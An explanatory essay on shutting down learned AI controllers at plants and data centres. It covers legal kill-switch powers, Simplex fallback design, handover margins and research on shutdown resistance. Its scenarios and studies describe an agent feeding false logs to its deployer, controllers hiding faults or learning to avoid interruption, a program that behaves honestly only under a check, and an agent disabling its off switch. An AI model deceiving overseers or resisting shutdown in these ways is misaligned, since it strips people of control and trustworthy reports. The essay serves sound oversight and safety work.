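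Whether to protect the company is harder to decide. A factory that loses its gas because of a mistaken shutdown suffers a loss, and the company is better placed than the factory to insure against it. Shielding the employee but not the company leaves the employee free to act and still gives the company a reason to maintain a good fallback.

### Cutting power to a data centre

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough if it escaped its deployer's control.

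The obstacle to unplugging a rogue AI is mainly legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or for computing in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court could order a disconnection, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first.

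The federal government has used its emergency power over the grid to keep a power plant running, rather than to shut one down. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the department relied on this section to order Michigan's Campbell power plant to keep running, although state and federal regulators had already determined that the grid didn't need the plant.

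The Brown paper identifies five failure modes that could defeat an order to cut the power, including difficulty finding the hardware on which the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties about the order itself. When data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid in July 2024, they kept running on their own backup power. The hardware may be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so more sites, including smaller ones, could host an agent than could have trained it.

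Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps. The first five are detection, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and compelled disconnection from the internet. Each can fail for a different reason. For example, the developer can't stop copies on machines it doesn't control, and a compelled disconnection has to reach every company that provides a network path.

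To show how all of the steps might fail, they describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, so the person authorised to stop the agent has no reason to do so.

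The paper diagnoses the problem but offers no design of its own. It mainly criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism applies well to the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency order. It also concedes that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

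Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, covers large electricity customers, typically those of 75 MW or more. For sites that connect after 2025, the utility must have a protocol for curtailing the customer when the grid operator orders utilities to cut off load. Any equipment needed to do this must be in place before the site connects. Certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.

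The law settles who gives the order, who carries it out, in what circumstances and with what equipment, which is more than any of the AI texts do. It would still be a poor way to stop an AI, because it is triggered by an electricity shortage rather than a model's behaviour, and a curtailed data centre may simply start its generators. Many sites that could host an agent are also smaller than 75 MW. The idea is not spreading everywhere, either. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in grid shortages.

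Most of these difficulties disappear for a plant, because its operators can remove an AI's control of the equipment without finding the computer the AI runs on. The selector works the same way whether the targets come from the next room or another country. Backup generators at the data centre make no difference, and the operators don't need a court order to change a setting in their own control room. Cutting the data centre's power, by contrast, would affect every other customer in the building.

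Disconnecting an agent at one plant protects only that plant. The agent in the Brown paper's scenario would still be inside the other organisations' systems, and somebody would still have to stop it. A government therefore needs the power to stop a model at its source as well as the power to order plants to disconnect it. The power to order disconnection is much easier to grant because it resembles what NERC's standards already do for power plants.

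### When a government orders a hosted model off

Governments have taken AI systems out of service before. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, effective immediately, three weeks after one of the cars had dragged a pedestrian. The order removed the software's authority to drive alone, but Cruise could still test the cars with a human driver at the wheel.

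The department could act that quickly because Cruise needed a permit. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A US plant that connects a hosted model to its equipment generally needs no AI-specific permit, so a regulator has no such permit to suspend.

Suppose the compressor station uses a hosted model, and the same model attacks a bank across the country. The Secretary of Homeland Security, using the powers in the July draft of the Kill Switch Act, orders the developer to stop the model everywhere. It has sent the station good targets all day, but at 18:10 they stop arriving. Three seconds later, the PLC detects the missing heartbeat and switches to its default table. The developer's notice reaches the owner's legal department at 18:40. If the station has no fallback,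 the dispatcher's first sign of the shutdown is a change in the pressure readings.

The plant owner would have little say after that. Under the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, only the company subject to the order can ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The developer may decide not to appeal, or may appeal on grounds unrelated to gas. A plant owner should at least be able to tell the Secretary how the order is affecting supply and ask for a change in its scope.

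One possible change is a grace period, in which the developer keeps serving plants for a few hours after it has cut off everyone else. This is reasonable if the problem is confined to one misused account. But if the model itself is at fault, or an attacker has taken control of it, a grace period leaves it running the equipment where it could do the most harm. Owners might also come to rely on the grace period instead of building a fallback. Plants need to be able to survive the sudden loss of their model anyway, because a broken cable could also cut them off. Immediate disconnection should therefore be the default, and any delay should require a reason specific to the site.

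Plants mostly need information from the government. The developer should keep a current list of customers whose equipment its model controls, with a telephone number for each control room that somebody answers at night. A shutdown order should state whether the model's recent outputs are suspect, so that a dispatcher who stops receiving targets knows whether to trust the last ones. The government should send the order to grid and pipeline operators at the same time as it sends it to the developer.

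The order would not cover a copy of the model on the station's own server, because the draft gives the Secretary no authority over the deployer.

When the Secretary lifts the order, the model may start sending targets again without warning, and the developer may have changed it in the meantime. The government should give permission to reconnect, but the control room should still decide whether to do so. The PLC should ignore the new targets until someone in the control room has checked the current version of the model and turned the selector back.

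## What runs the plant once the AI is disconnected?

At the compressor station, the dispatcher can hand control to the fallback controller in a second by turning the selector. The gas keeps flowing only if the fallback was already running on current readings, can recover the station from whatever state the learned controller left it in, and is familiar to the dispatcher. Montana's discarded draft required a fallback mechanism but set none of these conditions.

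### The handover

Suppose the learned controller is running the compressor at 5,400 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the fallback's table gives 5,000 rpm for the current flow. If the PLC switched to 5,000 rpm at once, the compressor would slow abruptly and might surge. The PLC should instead make what engineers call a bumpless transfer, starting from the current speed and lowering it gradually. At 100 rpm every minute, for example, the change would take four minutes.

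Many conventional controllers need more preparation as fallbacks because they add up their past errors, so they push harder the longer the pressure stays away from its setpoint. Suppose one runs in the background with a setpoint of 70 bar, while the learned controller holds the station at 70.5 bar for a day because demand is about to rise. The background controller's total grows all day, although its output isn't connected to anything, and when it takes over it slows the compressor far too much. To prevent this, engineers make the idle controller track the active one by constantly resetting this total so that the idle controller's output matches the compressor's actual speed.

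Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, set out a procedure for replacing one controller with another while a plant runs:

1. Create the new unit.
2. Give it live readings and let it compute, but only monitor its output.
3. Wait until its output settles.
4. Turn the old unit's output off and the new one's on.

A planned upgrade leaves time for all four steps, but an emergency leaves time only for the last. The fallback therefore has to complete the first three before the AI takes control, and it has to keep computing for as long as the AI is connected.

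Another way to avoid a jolt is to blend the two controllers' outputs and shift the weight from one to the other, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes. This could suit a learned controller that is only in unfamiliar conditions, but it is a poor choice for one that may be faulty or under an attacker's control, because the AI keeps some influence over the compressor until its weight reaches zero. Gradually lowering the compressor's speed from its current value is just as smooth and uses no further targets from the AI.

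### The Simplex architecture

The four-step procedure belongs to the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed so that factories could try new software without risking the process. An advanced controller normally runs the plant, a simpler and more trusted one stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a process used to make semiconductors.

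The design suits learned controllers because its safety doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), engineers don't have to verify the protection again each time somebody changes that controller. This avoids a lot of repeated work when an owner retrains a model every few months. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues also warn that the protection is no substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

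In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A short check can show whether the fast program's list is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. In a plant, there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. The decision module can instead predict what state the command would put the plant in, and reject it if the simple controller couldn't recover from that state.

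Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary software is based on control laws that the older 747 had used for over 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary software can keep it stable.

Everything depends on that range, which engineers call the set of recoverable states. It is smaller than the set of states that are still within limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The highest speed from which the brakes can still save the car is

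highest safe speed = √(2 × distance to the wall × braking rate)

so a decision module has to look at the speed as well as the distance.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the plant's safety is guaranteed only if the fallback and the decision module run in every control cycle, and that the original design covers only faults in the advanced controller. At the compressor station, the fallback and the decision module should therefore run on the PLC, not on the AI's server.

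Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace verification of the fallback, which can be difficult. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Designs of this kind store a safe plan for when a check doesn't finish in time, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), so somebody still has to prepare a last resort in advance. The same paper concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers know the region from which the fallback can recover. Overestimating the region makes the switch come too late, while underestimating it makes the plant run on its fallback more often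 than necessary.

### A pressure margin for the station

At the station, the handover should keep the outlet pressure below 73 bar, where the SIS trips and the gas stops. Suppose the worst targets that the PLC accepts can raise the pressure by 0.5 bar per minute. The pressure keeps rising after the fallback takes over, because the compressor slows gradually. If the rate of rise falls steadily to zero over two minutes, the pressure climbs by another 0.5 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.5 bar.

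Suppose also that the PLC compares the pressure with the handover limit only when new targets arrive, once a minute. The pressure could pass the limit just after one check and rise by 0.5 bar before the next. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual way to allow for this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. For the station, this gives:

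handover limit = trip limit − rise between checks − rise after the handover = 73 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 72 bar

| Handover limit | Worst pressure when the fallback takes over | Peak pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 bar | 73 bar or more | Not relevant | The SIS trips before the fallback can act |
| 72.5 bar | 73 bar | Not relevant | The SIS trips as the fallback takes over |
| 72 bar | 72.5 bar | 73 bar | On the edge of a trip |
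| 71.5 bar | 72 bar | 72.5 bar | The station keeps running |

Switching to the fallback at the trip limit is useless, because the fallback would have no room to slow the compressor. Switching at 71.5 bar works and leaves a margin of half a bar in case the sensor reads low. Slowing the compressor more gently, by 50 rpm per minute instead of 100, would use up that margin, because the pressure would rise by 1 bar over four minutes.

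A faster fault also needs a much larger margin, because doubling the speed of the rise quadruples the pressure added while it fades. If bad targets could raise the pressure by 1 bar per minute, the rise would take four minutes to fade and add 2 bar. The pressure could rise another bar between checks, so the handover limit would be 70 bar. That is the station's normal pressure, so the learned controller could never be in control. Checking every second would raise the limit to nearly 71 bar. The owner could also narrow the range of speeds that the PLC accepts, so that no target could cause such a fast rise.

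How early to switch also depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues write that its designers made it wait until there were under 1.5 seconds to spare, so that it would not interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves. One pilot thought a single false rescue would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. At the station, where a needless handover causes little disruption, the owner should accept a wider margin and more false alarms.

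### Learned controllers in real plants

A few companies have let learned controllers run equipment and have described how it returns to conventional control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google gave direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, the system, which ran in the cloud, read thousands of sensors and chose the actions that it predicted would use the least energy. A local controller at the data centre checked those actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then took over.

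Google reported that energy savings, compared with performance before the AI had control, grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. It deliberately gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. In its article, Google doesn't say how often operators exited AI control or how the cooling behaved afterwards. Cooling is also an easier case, because equipment that can wait five minutes for its next command has time for a gradual handover.

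The chemical industry has a longer-running example. In March 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that its learned controller had run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR then and belongs to ENEOS Materials now. That April, a new version of the controller began operating two valves. In March 2023, after almost a year, the companies announced that ENEOS would officially adopt it, which Yokogawa (2023) called a world first.

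The plant introduced the AI gradually. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at one stage typed the AI's outputs into the control system by hand, before the AI controlled the plant directly. In the announcement reproduced in Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, the companies say the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. An ordinary automatic controller might also have saved some of that steam, so the figure doesn't show how much the learning contributed. The comparison also suggests that if the AI failed, operators who used to run the column by hand and now rarely do would have to take over.

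All of these results come from companies with an interest in the product. Yokogawa sponsored even the recent coverage of its 2026 conference in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The claims are plausible, and a controller that ran for nearly a year is decent evidence that the technology can work. But the results are weak evidence about shutdown, because a fallback is rarely used during long, successful operation.

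There is less evidence from power grids. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. This funding is for development and doesn't show that a learned controller is running a grid today. A legislature that acts now would be writing rules for learned grid controllers before most utilities have installed any.

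### Degrading in steps

An owner can plan for levels of operation between full AI control and none. Under graceful degradation, a system loses functions in planned steps instead of all at once. Offshore's *Fault tolerant, hot swappable subsea control architecture can improve reliability* describes a safety system that already does this, dropping from safety integrity level (SIL) 3 to SIL 2 when a processor fails. If the process can tolerate SIL 2 for a short time, it can keep running while technicians replace the processor.

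For a learned controller, the steps form a ladder of four modes. The conditions below are examples for the compressor station.

| Mode | What the learned controller may do | Enter this mode when | Move up a step when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Set any target that the PLC accepts | It has run for a week within narrowed limits without a fault, and an engineer approves | Already at the top |
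| Narrowed limits | Set speeds within 3 per cent of the fallback's | Gas temperature or flow leaves the range in the training data | Readings have stayed in range for a day, and an engineer approves |
| Advice only | Suggest targets to the dispatcher once an hour, while the fallback runs the station | The PLC rejects three targets in an hour, or the owner installs a new version of the model | Engineers have reviewed a week of suggestions and approved them |
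| Disconnected | Nothing; its targets go only to an engineers' log | Pressure reaches 71.5 bar, the heartbeat stops, somebody finds evidence of tampering, or a person orders it | Engineers have found and corrected the cause, and a person turns the selector |

A controller may move down any number of steps at once but should move back up only one at a time. Each reduced mode also needs a time limit, like the short period at SIL 2. Otherwise the station may stay in that mode for months because nobody has to decide whether to leave it. In "advice only", a dispatcher who accepts every suggestion gives the AI back its control authority. A serious fault should therefore take the station straight to "disconnected", where the dispatcher can't see the AI's targets.

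The 2025 guidance from CISA and its co-authors supports most of this arrangement. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. AI systems should "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. Owners should also update their existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways an AI can fail, and define a known good state so staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup.

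The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each owner. That is sensible for a document that covers dams as well as factories, but an inspector can't check a threshold that nobody has written down. A law could make the advice mandatory by requiring each deployer to define in writing its modes, the measurements that cause a step down, and who may approve a step up.

### When the controller hides the fault

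The ladder works only if faults become visible, and a capable controller can hide them. Suppose the station's recycle valve starts to leak, so that some gas flows back from the compressor's outlet to its inlet. The learned controller compensates by raising the speed from 5,000 to 5,400 rpm over three weeks. The outlet pressure stays at 70 bar, and no alarm sounds. Then the network fails and the fallback takes over. It sets the speed to 5,000 rpm, using a table that engineers drew up for a valve that closes properly, and the station delivers too little gas.

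The fallback could control the station as designed, but the station had changed. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, identifies this as a limit of the Simplex architecture. A physical failure can change how the plant behaves, and the original design may then be unable to control it. The paper proposes a more robust version that handles both software and physical failures.

Disconnecting a plant's AI can be most dangerous when the AI has been compensating well for a fault, because the compensation can hide how serious the fault is. On 19 February 1985, an engine of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by making larger and larger corrections, which masked how unbalanced the aircraft had become. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained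 control. US investigators blamed the captain for not monitoring the instruments and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

The remedy is to monitor the controller's effort as well as its results. The fallback already runs in the background, so the PLC can continuously compare the AI's speed setting with the fallback's. The two will differ even in a healthy station, because the owner bought the learned controller to do better than the fallback's table. A change in the gap is therefore more informative than the gap itself. If it was 2 per cent in the first month and has grown to 8, somebody should inspect the equipment while the AI still has control.

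Sha and colleagues also suggest comparing the two controllers when the plant is far from its setpoint. Any reasonable controller will then make a large correction in the same direction, so two sound controllers should roughly agree, even if they differ in ordinary conditions. If the pressure is well above target and the learned controller would raise the speed while the fallback would lower it, the PLC should hand control to the fallback.

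### Can people still run the plant?

A fallback that depends on people can deteriorate even when its equipment is well maintained. CISA and its co-authors warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that staff may miss safety-related information if the AI misses it. They cite no study that measures this risk.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. If pipeline dispatchers are similar, they will remember how to enter a compressor speed but may be slow to work out which speed the pipeline needs.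 This is only a reasonable guess, because the sample was small and flying differs from running a pipeline.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) notes that people must stay competent at some tasks that have a large effect on the grid but come up so rarely that a person may never perform them in a whole career. NERC's training standard already requires grid operators to list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on and to verify that staff can do each one. That list could include running the system without the AI.

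Dispatchers at the compressor station need planned practice because real handovers are rare. If the station switches to its fallback twice a year and five dispatchers share the shifts, each will handle a switch about once every two and a half years. A dispatcher who joined after the AI arrived may never have run the line without it. If the station ran on its fallback for ten planned shifts a year, each dispatcher would get two. This would use some extra fuel. The owner should schedule the first sessions for mild weather, when mistakes do less harm, and a few of the later ones for cold days.

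CISA and its co-authors also recommend training staff to check an AI's outputs against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses. At an unstaffed station, this means giving the dispatcher readings that don't pass through the AI's server.

Staff need the capacity to keep the fallback running as well as the skill to run it. A dispatcher can probably work from a table of speeds for one evening while watching the rest of the line. But if the developer withdraws the model because of a serious flaw, the station may need its fallback for months, and the owner may have to hire people or limit how much gas the station promises to deliver. A deployer should state how long its fallback can run, with how many staff, and at what share of normal capacity.

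### Giving control back

A return to normal pressure does not show that the controller that caused the trouble has been repaired, so it is not enough reason to let the AI resume automatically. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a paper on robotics, describes a decision module that does switch back when the system is safe and stable, which may be right for a robot that briefly came too close to an obstacle.

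Suppose the station's learned controller has a fault that always drives the pressure up. The decision module disconnects it at 71.5 bar, and if it reconnects the AI as soon as the pressure falls below 71.5, control will keep switching back and forth. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out valves. A common remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the reconnection limit apart from the disconnection limit. Suppose the AI is reconnected only below 70.5 bar and takes two minutes to drive the pressure back up to 71.5. If the fallback then takes four minutes to bring the pressure down, the cycle lasts six minutes and control still switches twenty times an hour.

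Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this kind of release from a latched one, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's decision after assessing the problem. The IEC's reset rule is a latch, and the selector should follow it. The resulting loss, mostly of fuel, is greatest at remote sites, where a brief network fault could keep the AI out of service until a technician arrives to turn the selector.

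The four-step replacement procedure also works for reconnection, with the AI as the new unit. Engineers first find and correct the cause of the disconnection. The learned controller then reads live data and computes targets that are logged but not applied, and the engineers compare them with the fallback's targets. If the developer has changed the model, the engineers should treat it as a new controller. The AI then regains control one step at a time, starting on a day of steady demand, while the fallback keeps tracking it.

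Running the AI in the background can't prove that it is ready. The log shows which speed the AI would have chosen, but not how the pipeline would have responded, because the compressor was following the fallback. A controller may also appear to work during a week of mild weather and then fail on the first cold night. The period of narrowed limits therefore matters because only then can engineers watch the station respond to the AI's own targets while a mistake would do little harm.

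When several sites are reconnected, some may need to switch together. Sha and colleagues describe a two-phase method for such units. The system waits until every new unit is steady, switches them all at once, and returns to the old ones if any switch fails. This would suit two neighbouring compressor stations whose controllers work as a pair, because a station following AI targets might work against one following a table. The method would be wrong for the 300 battery sites, which should be reconnected in small groups with the grid operator's agreement.

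## Can a learned controller resist being shut down?

The usual calculation of a shutdown's reliability assumes that the machine has no influence on whether the shutdown works. That is true of a pump but may not be true of a learned controller. People who worry about this say that an AI might "resist" being shut down, but they use "resist" for three different problems.

An AI system can resist shutdown, or appear to, in three ways. The first is malfunction. For example, after the dispatcher at the compressor station disconnects the learned controller, the server restarts and a badly written script reconnects it. The second is a side effect of training. A controller that lost reward whenever someone disconnected it can learn behaviour that makes disconnection less likely. The third is goal-directed behaviour by a general AI agent, which can read instructions, make plans and use software tools.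 Such an agent might work out that it can't finish its job once the dispatcher has turned the selector, and look for a way around it.

Better programming fixes the script, and a different training method may remove the side effect. Nobody has a general way to keep a capable agent that pursues a goal from resisting shutdown.

### Malfunction after an interruption

A controller can behave badly after an interruption even if it has no incentive to avoid interruptions. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that has to reach its destination through moving traffic. Its sensors show only part of the traffic, so its controller keeps a memory of what it has observed. When a pilot or a collision-avoidance system takes over, the controller keeps updating that memory with readings from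 manoeuvres it did not choose. The risk of a collision is higher after the controller regains control. The altered memory leads to different actions, which change the flight path and therefore the next readings, so the error can persist.

The researchers also tried three designs that signal to the network when something is overriding it. The best one had 74 per cent fewer collisions after an interruption and flew just as well when nobody interrupted it.

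The station's learned controller is in a similar position whenever it runs in the background while the fallback sets the compressor's speed. If it has a memory, it could become less fit to resume control after a week of logging targets that the compressor doesn't follow. A compressor is very different from a drone in traffic, so this is only a reason to check, which engineers could do by comparing the controller with a copy whose memory they have cleared.

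### How training can teach avoidance

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the controller towards actions that lead to more reward over time. If interruptions reduce the reward, training also shifts the controller away from actions that lead to interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore earns an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted the boxes brought in and did not intend the shutdowns to change the task.

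Suppose the compressor station's owner rewards the learned controller for saving fuel and keeps training it while it operates. The fallback burns more fuel, so every handover reduces the controller's reward. Some of what it learns as a result is useful, such as keeping the pressure well below the handover limit. But if the dispatcher tends to disconnect the AI after any sudden jump in speed, the controller could also learn to reach the same risky speed in small steps that the dispatcher doesn't notice. It could learn this without representing a dispatcher or a switch.

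Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the controller's own actions, and to train it with a method that disregards the change. They call a controller safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it tends towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Two classic training methods differ in how they estimate what an action is worth:

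Q-learning: value = reward now + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa: value = reward now + discount × value of the next action actually taken

When a person imposes the next action and the result is poor, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the situation that led to the intervention. Q-learning does not, because its update uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not that action was taken.

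In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents," an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step, or 1 at every step on a route where people may interrupt it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so the totals are 1.8 and 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt at least half the time, the interruptible route is worth no more than 1.75. An agent trained with Sarsa then learns to take the 1.8 route, while one trained with Q-learning still values the interruptible route at 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, so that the update after an interruption uses an action the agent would have chosen itself.

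The proofs cover a finite number of situations that the controller can visit repeatedly, and they describe what it will have learned after unlimited time. They also require that some interruptions not take effect, so that the controller can explore what happens without them. No plant could allow that at a trip limit, though a simulator could. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a controller's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

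### Small experiments with overrides

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether two newer methods would resist interruption. A simulated robot had to pass through a corridor where an interruption stopped it half the time, and a button off the direct path disabled the interruption. A method called A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not press it, but only after the researchers changed their program to record the action the robot carried out instead of the one it had proposed. Likewise, if a plant trains on its own records and the PLC replaces a target, the training data must contain the replacement.

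Versions of the same algorithm can also respond differently to being overridden. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that one version of Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does, while another learns to steer towards situations where overrides restrict it less. The behaviour depends on the exact quantity that training maximises, so a regulator couldn't rule out resistance to shutdown with a list of approved algorithm names.

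In their main experiment, a program could do a task in simulation or in reality, where it earned more. In either place it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Before each real attempt, a supervisor ran the program in simulation, and aborted the real attempt if the program exploited the flaw there. The methods gave different results, and each gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs:

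- Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping it.
- The version of Sarsa that takes overrides into account chose the simulation, where nobody intervened.
- An evolutionary method, which keeps whichever variants earn the most, produced a program that was honest in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

The last program faced only three situations and was far too simple to form an intention to deceive. The search found only that passing the check increased the reward. Q-learning received little reward, but its result was the most useful for oversight because it made the flaw in the reward obvious.

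Indifference to overrides has a drawback too. In another test, the methods that did not interfere with an off switch also failed to avoid a hazard that made their later actions partly random. A controller that ignores every difference between what it commands and what happens may not learn to protect a drive that is wearing out and has begun to respond erratically.

Grid researchers sometimes train controllers to avoid interventions. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) presents a tool for training learned controllers for equipment such as batteries and heat pumps. A safeguard replaces any unsafe command, and training can subtract a penalty from the reward each time it does so. This is sensible as long as the controller can avoid the penalty only by proposing safe commands. It becomes risky if the controller can also affect what the safeguard measures or when a person looks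 at the screen.

An owner can freeze the controller before it enters service so that it can't learn from later handovers, but it will keep any avoidance it learned earlier.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the owner instead uses a general model as an agent to run the station. The agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such an agent would do better by not disabling its off switch.

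In their game, the machine must decide whether to take a particular action. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

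Say the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. If the person always judges correctly, the two main choices are worth:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

deferring = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could either help or do harm. Deferring is better in that case because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm.

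Human error reduces the advantage of deferring. If the person makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, for good and bad actions alike, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*. At one error in ten, that is 6.8, still well above the 4 from acting at once. If the person errs in more than one case in three, the machine does better by acting at once.

Certainty removes the advantage as well, and the two effects combine:

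| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is 95 per cent sure it is right will calculate that it does slightly better by ignoring a person who errs one time in ten, even if its confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a different model, in which a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if people are imperfect.

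Only needless shutdowns can make deferring worse than acting at once. If the person never stops a good action but misses every bad one, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. This is awkward for a law that protects operators who disconnect an AI by mistake, since those mistakes can make bypassing the operators worthwhile. A good fallback largely solves the problem. If the station earns 9 on its fallback instead of nothing, a needless disconnection loses 1 instead of 10, and the person would have to be wrong almost nine times in ten before acting at once became better than deferring.

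Designers can't simply make the machine very unsure of itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. At the station, the dispatcher would be approving targets all day. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. They name a further limitation of the game, which is that the machine can learn what the person wants only from the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

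The game also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem in its own right.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the problem without that assumption. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite its default incentive to resist. Nayebi (2026) describes this as a more neutral target than trying to specify everything people value. An agent with a shutdown button should:

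- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not cause anyone to press it;
- make sure that any new agents it creates can be shut down too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

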